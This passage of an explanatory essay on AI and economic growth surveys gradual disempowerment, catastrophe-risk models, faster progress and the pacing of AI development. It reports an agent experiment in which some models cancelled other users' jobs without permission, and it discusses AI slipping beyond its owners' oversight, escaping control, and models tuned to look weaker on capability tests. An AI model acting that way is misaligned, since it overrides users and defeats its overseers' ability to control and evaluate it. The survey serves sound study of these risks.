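Economic models also tend to treat people's preferences as fixed. Parents can change many of a five-year-old's preferences by explaining consequences or by offering something new. AI far more capable than adults might be able to change adults' preferences in the same way. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and adults might come to need similar protection.

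A third assumption is that the state enforces property rights. Owning a company often amounts to an entry in a database, which has value only while a government is able and willing to defend it. If AI came to control governments or their security forces, owners couldn't rely on that protection.

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a conclusion that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6 percent. The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because it treats the assumptions as independent and because a conclusion can often hold even if one of them is wrong.

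In the discussion that followed, one participant replied that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share hold despite the criticism. When machines build more machines, output grows regardless of who uses it. The labour share falls when machines replace workers, whether the machines belong to people or to themselves.

This reply is right about how much an economy would produce and how little of it workers would earn, but it doesn't help predict who would benefit. A small shareholder whose savings grow a hundredfold is rich only if the shares still entitle their owner to something. Economists can drop these assumptions, as Korinek and Lockwood did when they worked out how to tax capital that AI systems own.

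### Whether obedient AI would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials. But it finds little reason to think that these people would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued goals their owners didn't share. An aligned AI system would tell the dentist what her money was doing and build the clinic when she asked. *How to Count AIs* adds that the human owners of AI-run companies wouldn't be inclined to let AI use the companies' assets for its own whims.

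Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does as it is told. Companies and governments deploy most AI, and a system that faithfully serves a company works to help that company beat its rivals. A board might review its AI chief executive's decisions every week at first, then every month, then once a year, because each review slows the company down. After a few years the directors no longer know what the company is doing, even though the AI has obeyed them throughout.

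This disagreement is partly about what counts as aligned. Critics would say that an AI chief executive that let its board lose track of the company was never aligned. If AI systems were aligned in this stronger sense, owners could keep control, but they might have to pay for it, and how much they would have to pay matters a great deal.

In a simple example, two automated investment funds start at the same size and earn 20 percent a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second pays a twentieth of its earnings to people and so grows by 19 percent a year. After 50 years, the second fund is about 6,000 times its original size and two-thirds the size of the first. Paying people this share would therefore hardly slow a fund's growth. But if human supervision reduced growth to 15 percent a year, the supervised fund would be only an eighth as large as the first after 50 years.

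The argument for gradual disempowerment is much stronger if supervision takes a lot of effort. It might not, because an owner who wants a clinic only needs to check that the clinic exists, not approve every trade that paid for it. Aligned AI could do much of the remaining checking. This is a good reason to think careful owners of aligned AI could stay in control, but it doesn't show that people who own no AI could.

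### Whether owners and governments could stop the drift

Owners who saw that competition was weakening their control could agree to slow down together, or governments could force them to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* stresses that only a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few AI companies would matter. A small group can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of firms. It could also ask its own AI systems what the competition was likely to lead to.

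Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. Governments could also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. These figures would measure people's control over the economy more directly than GDP or household wealth does.

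Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on AI mostly a stopgap. The more income a rule costs, the more companies gain by getting round it. If only some countries adopted the rules, the strongest economies might be the ones where people had the least influence. Relying on the state could also be a problem, because people living on payments from a government that no longer needed them would depend on officials instead of companies.

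Automated companies might be hard to regulate. Alexander gives the example of a ride-hailing app with no company behind it. The software takes payment in a digital currency and uses part of the money to rent the computers it runs on. A government that banned the app could arrest the programmer, but it could shut the service down only by arresting the drivers and passengers. Industries that need factories or large data centres would be easier to regulate, because inspectors can find those sites.

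Rival countries have avoided nuclear war for 80 years, so they can restrain themselves when they expect a disaster. But a nuclear attack would be sudden and obvious. A slow loss of control would be more like climate change, where acting is costly now and much of the benefit comes decades later.

### Whether people would notice and reverse it

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that in *Gradual Disempowerment*, each change makes the next more likely and meets no resistance. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. Beliefs about AI could have large effects by themselves, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI may lead people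 to cause a great upheaval before such AI exists.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might try to use the state or public opinion to protect their economic power, but argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence both, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Christiano adds that people may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether AI was serving people worse than today's companies do.

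Noticing the problem also wouldn't be enough if people had already lost the means to act. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the changes would eventually become impossible to undo, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, would oppose reversing them.

Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. Its chances would be best early on, while companies still needed people to build data centres and run power plants. But that is also when AI's benefits would be most visible and the loss of control hardest to prove.

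### An experiment with agents that serve different people

There is limited experimental evidence that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, can serve each person separately and still fail the group as a whole. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each person had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone, using five AI models and 77 simulated scenarios that each involved sharing something scarce.

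In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their corrections into a piece of software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the group obtained, and the third shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced patient. The last column shows the results after Paliskara and colleagues added a remedy. For the computing budget, they added an agent that led the others and was told to put the most valuable jobs first. For the software deadline, they added a leader and an order of priority that every agent knew. For the clinic, they only made the instructions stricter.

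| Setting | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Software deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 95% |

A fourth setting resembles the test of control. A group placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. One agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed without having received it.

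These failures only weakly support the theory of gradual disempowerment, because they came mostly from poor coordination rather than competition between companies. In the larger groups sharing a computing budget, for example, many agents never did anything. Some models also cancelled other users' jobs without permission, though Opus 5 never did. The agents had no profits to make or rivals to beat. More capable models might also coordinate much better.

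The remedies were often simple. In the software setting, Opus 5 did about as well without a leader as with one, as long as every agent knew which corrections mattered most. For the shared orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and made the agents read their messages before paying. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in unchanged reruns.

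This supports the critics who think better rules could keep AI responsive to people. But Paliskara and colleagues could appoint leaders and rewrite every agent's instructions, and they point out that neither remedy may be available in shared systems that develop on their own. In a real market, each agent would answer to a different customer, and somebody would have to persuade or force all the customers to accept the same rules. Giving every decision to a single agent would avoid that problem, but then everyone would depend on whoever controlled it.

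## Whether faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe

Losing control of AI could deprive people of their influence over the economy and, at worst, lead to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. People who say AI-driven growth makes such a catastrophe more likely may be making any of three claims.

Faster growth could come with a higher risk of catastrophe because the technology behind it is itself dangerous. An AI system able to run a laboratory might also be able to overpower the people who built it. In that case the technology would cause both the growth and the danger, so slowing the economy without restricting the technology, for example by taxing house-building, would not make anyone safer.

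Another claim is that faster growth brings other dangerous technologies sooner. If AI speeds up biological research, a cheap method for making a pandemic virus might arrive in 2035 instead of 2060.

People also worry that growth will outpace the institutions that manage such technologies. The virus would be less of a threat if governments had already agreed on rules for selling DNA, but negotiating those rules may take years, however fast the laboratories work.

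### How much risk growth would be worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) works out when society should stop using an AI that makes people rich but might also kill them all. In his simplest model, society runs the AI for T years, during which consumption per person grows at rate g and each year carries a risk δ of extinction. If humanity survives, it then switches the AI off and keeps its higher consumption forever.

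Let u(c) be how good a year of life is at consumption c, counting death as zero. Society chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

which is the chance of surviving multiplied by how good life is for survivors. Running the AI for a little longer costs δ × u(c), because people might lose everything. It gains g × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is the value of one more dollar. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain:

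u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. A typical figure for the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years remaining, which is about six times the average yearly consumption of about $40,000.

If AI brings growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, another year of growth adds 10 percent to consumption. With a year of life worth six times annual consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, so society should continue. But as people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

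How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Under log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. If γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level.

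| | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption at the end (today = 1) | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

At 1.5, a common middle estimate for γ, the same formula gives about 8 years and a risk of 8 percent.

Jones describes the yearly risks he uses as "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 2 percent a year, g/δ would be 5. This is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values γ has. At that growth rate, the dividing line is a risk of about 1.7 percent a year.

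The value of γ matters so much because it can limit how good life gets. When γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and could never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would improve life by only a sixth. In Jones's second model, people take the whole extinction risk at once, and the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. With γ at 2, a risk above about 7 percent would be too high even if AI made consumption infinite immediately. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to trust the more cautious results.

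Poorer people have more to gain from growth. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. People with different levels of consumption could therefore disagree about whether to build AI even if they agree about how dangerous it is.

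Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction even more than faster growth does. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent and also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the second model with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. This is because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer.

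Caring about future generations doesn't necessarily justify more caution, because they would live longer too. If the same number of people are born every year and all generations count equally, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

These high figures depend on a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If people could make AI safer first and get the same cures ten years later, going ahead now would risk extinction only to get the cures ten years sooner. Suppose humanity would last another 1,000 years, and longer lives would make each year worth 2 units instead of 1. A ten-year delay would lose 10 units of value, while extinction would lose about 2,000. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about half a percentage point. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while researchers can still reduce the risk. He also notes that his model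 treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, whereas many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse.

### Whether speeding up history brings its end forward

Jones's model leaves out dangers from other sources that AI might bring sooner. Economists usually count faster progress as a lasting gain because people reach each higher standard of living earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that whether faster progress is a lasting gain depends on how humanity's history ends.

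Imagine a civilisation that lasts five years. Its quality of life is 10 in the first year and rises by 1 every year. Now suppose that a burst of progress puts it a year ahead in everything:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| Burst, same end date | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| Burst, end comes a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | – | 50 |

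If an asteroid is going to destroy the civilisation at the end of the fifth year, progress replaces a year at 10 with a year at 15. But if people are going to destroy themselves soon after inventing some weapon, progress also brings the weapon forward, and they lose a year at 10 without gaining one at 15. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

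Ord argues that historians can't show that progress is good overall just by showing how much it has improved people's lives so far, because it might also have shortened humanity's future. He doesn't claim that progress is bad, or say which kind of ending is more likely. He suggests that it may be better to speed up some kinds of progress than others. Better institutions, for example, seem less likely to destroy civilisation than more powerful technology.

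### How faster growth could make people safer

Ord's weapon comes at a particular stage of progress and ends history soon afterwards. Other dangers persist and could cause a catastrophe in any year. For example, two nuclear-armed countries might go to war even if nobody invents anything new, so they would be safer if they reached a lasting solution sooner. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster growth usually makes humanity more likely to survive such dangers.

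Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and that an effective defence would take 200 years to develop at the current pace of research. The total risk over that period is 18 percent. If research went twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 100 years and the total risk would be 10 percent. If research stopped, the danger would never end, and the total risk would reach 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. Stopping all progress would therefore be safe in the long run only if today's world were already safe.

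Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption, so people should be willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect the risk of catastrophe to rise at first and later fall, as some economists think pollution does when countries get richer. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

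In their illustration, γ is 1.5 and the risk of extinction today is 0.1 percent a year. The risk starts to fall after about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small for such a large jump, but the effect is the opposite of what happens to the civilisation with the weapon.

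The benefit could disappear if some technologies sped up more than others. Suppose a dangerous virus is 20 years of research away and a vaccine against it is 30, so people would be exposed for 10 years. If AI makes virus design ten times as fast and vaccine development twice as fast, the virus arrives after 2 years and the vaccine after 15. People would then be exposed for 13 years, starting 18 years sooner.

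The effect also depends on whether the danger comes from having technologies or from developing them. If each invention is a single gamble, making the same inventions faster doesn't change the total risk. But if trying many new things at once is more dangerous, faster progress adds to the risk. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a limit beyond which going faster makes people less safe.

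Suppose the world needs another 100 years of progress, at the present pace, to become safe, and that existing dangers add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe each year until then. Suppose also that new technologies add 2.5 points in total at the present pace, and that this total doubles whenever the pace doubles, because people have less time to check each technology.

| Pace of progress | Years until the world is safe | Risk from existing dangers | Risk from new technologies | Total risk |
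|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 200 | 20% | 1.25% | 21% |
| Present pace | 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Four times as fast | 25 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Ten times as fast | 10 | 1% | 25% | 26% |

The numbers are invented, and adding the two risks together slightly overstates the total. But they show that someone could consistently want to double the pace of progress and still oppose a tenfold increase, which is closer to what AI's developers predict.

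Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth assumes that governments set sensible safety rules. They acknowledge that other researchers think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a participant objected to an early version of their paper, arguing that countries, however rich, may pursue dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. This objection is especially strong for AI, because companies and countries are racing to build it.

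Wealth from AI might also come too late to pay for making AI safe, since people would have to build the dangerous systems before getting rich from them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people who expect to be rich have a more valuable future to protect, and so have a reason to spend more on safety now. But by Jones's figures with γ at 2, this effect would be small, because even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better.

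Much of the safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model comes from richer societies choosing stricter rules, so none of this is an argument against regulating dangerous technology.

### Whether institutions could keep up

Governments can make sensible rules only if they have time to understand what they are regulating. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which would leave governments far less time.

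Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold and each unit could do ten times as much work as a year earlier. If AI research effort equaled human research effort this year and the trend continued, total research effort would be 13 times as large next year and more than 300 times as large the year after. Discoveries would speed up by less than that, since some experiments can't be rushed.

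To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

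The danger comes from technology speeding up while people think and negotiate at the same pace. If both sped up tenfold, the same events would just take a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Laws and treaties would fall behind for the same reason. Countries took 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima to open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. If technology moved ten times as fast and diplomats took just as long, a similar treaty would arrive after 230 years' worth of technological change. A four-year presidential term would span 40 years' worth of change.

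AI could help institutions work faster. It might draft a treaty in an afternoon, predict how each country would respond and check whether everyone was complying. But people would still have to read the treaty, argue about it and decide whether to trust the other side. AI would also speed up some fields more than others. Researchers can do mathematics and much of computer science without physical experiments, whereas drug developers have to test their products on people. Defences that need such testing could therefore lag behind attacks that don't need it.

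MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare for a faster century, though they don't claim it would be worse overall. They put particular emphasis on steps that would be impossible later. For example, countries might agree to share power while nobody knows who will lead in AI, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Governments could also spread data centres and chip factories across several democracies, remove rules that stop officials from using advanced AI, and start designing laws for new problems, such as who owns resources in space.

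*Radical Optionality* points out that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too soon and lose their chance to act if they wait. It therefore recommends that governments now build up their ability to regulate. This seems reasonable, because inspectors and experts would be useful under almost any rules they later chose.

### Using AI gradually while its harms are uncertain

Governments could also gain time by slowing the spread of AI through the economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology when nobody yet knows whether it will prove harmful.

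In one example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would happen after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it at that point could not switch back to the old one, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times its output. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best plan in this example is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others slowly at first and faster later, until all have adopted the technology after about 40 years.

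Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Under that assumption, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year.

Waiting also costs less compared with what is at stake. If people discount the future by 4 percent a year, and no disaster happens, the technology's total value in years of current output is

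1 / (0.04 − growth rate).

The total is about 71 years of output at a growth rate of 2.6 percent and 500 years at 3.8 percent, so waiting a year gives up a much smaller fraction of it when growth is faster.

In the formula, the total value would be infinite if growth were 4 percent or more, so the model doesn't apply to the 10 percent growth that optimists predict. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally quickly however few industries use the technology. If they discover AI's flaws mainly by using it, very slow adoption would delay that discovery. Despite these objections, there is still a case for keeping AI out of places where mistakes would be both severe and permanent until it has a good record elsewhere.

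Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too fast, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI more heavily in industries where it could do the most harm to others, or banning it there until the risk is low enough.

The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and a company that caused a smaller disaster might be unable to pay for it.

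### Slowing AI on purpose

A dangerous AI system could do harm before any industry adopted it, so some proposals would slow its development as well. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to use the time to improve its security and make its models more reliably behave as people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if safety hadn't improved enough by January.

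Amodei still considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary delays, though the earlier disclosure makes this delay more likely to be real, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risks.

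The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later. One company's delay has little effect on the arrival date if its rivals keep going and its own researchers keep running smaller experiments.

A delay that short could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks well. In the earlier illustration, delaying AI-assisted medicine by a year leads to 20 million more deaths, so a delay of two and a half days leads to about 140,000, or about 1 in 60,000 of the people alive today. Even counting only those people, the delay would save lives on balance if the extra safety work lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 60,000. A year-long delay at every company would have to lower it by about a quarter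 of a percentage point. Whether it did would depend on what the companies learned in that year, and waiting without doing safety work might achieve nothing.

Amodei also wants governments to require independent testing and to block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. These rules would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, so no company would fall behind the others by being careful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that Amodei gives no support for his claim that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

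Members of the US Congress have drafted a bill that could go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, and these evaluators could partly solve that problem.

A speed limit would be harder to enforce than a ban on particular models, because officials would need a reliable measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to make their models look weaker on the tests. It also wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so China could move ahead if the limit slowed American companies by more than their lead of 6 to 12 months. That would matter less to someone who thinks advanced AI would escape everyone's control whichever country built it.

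The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, those measures would take effect in mid-2028, only about six months before the date by which Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor.
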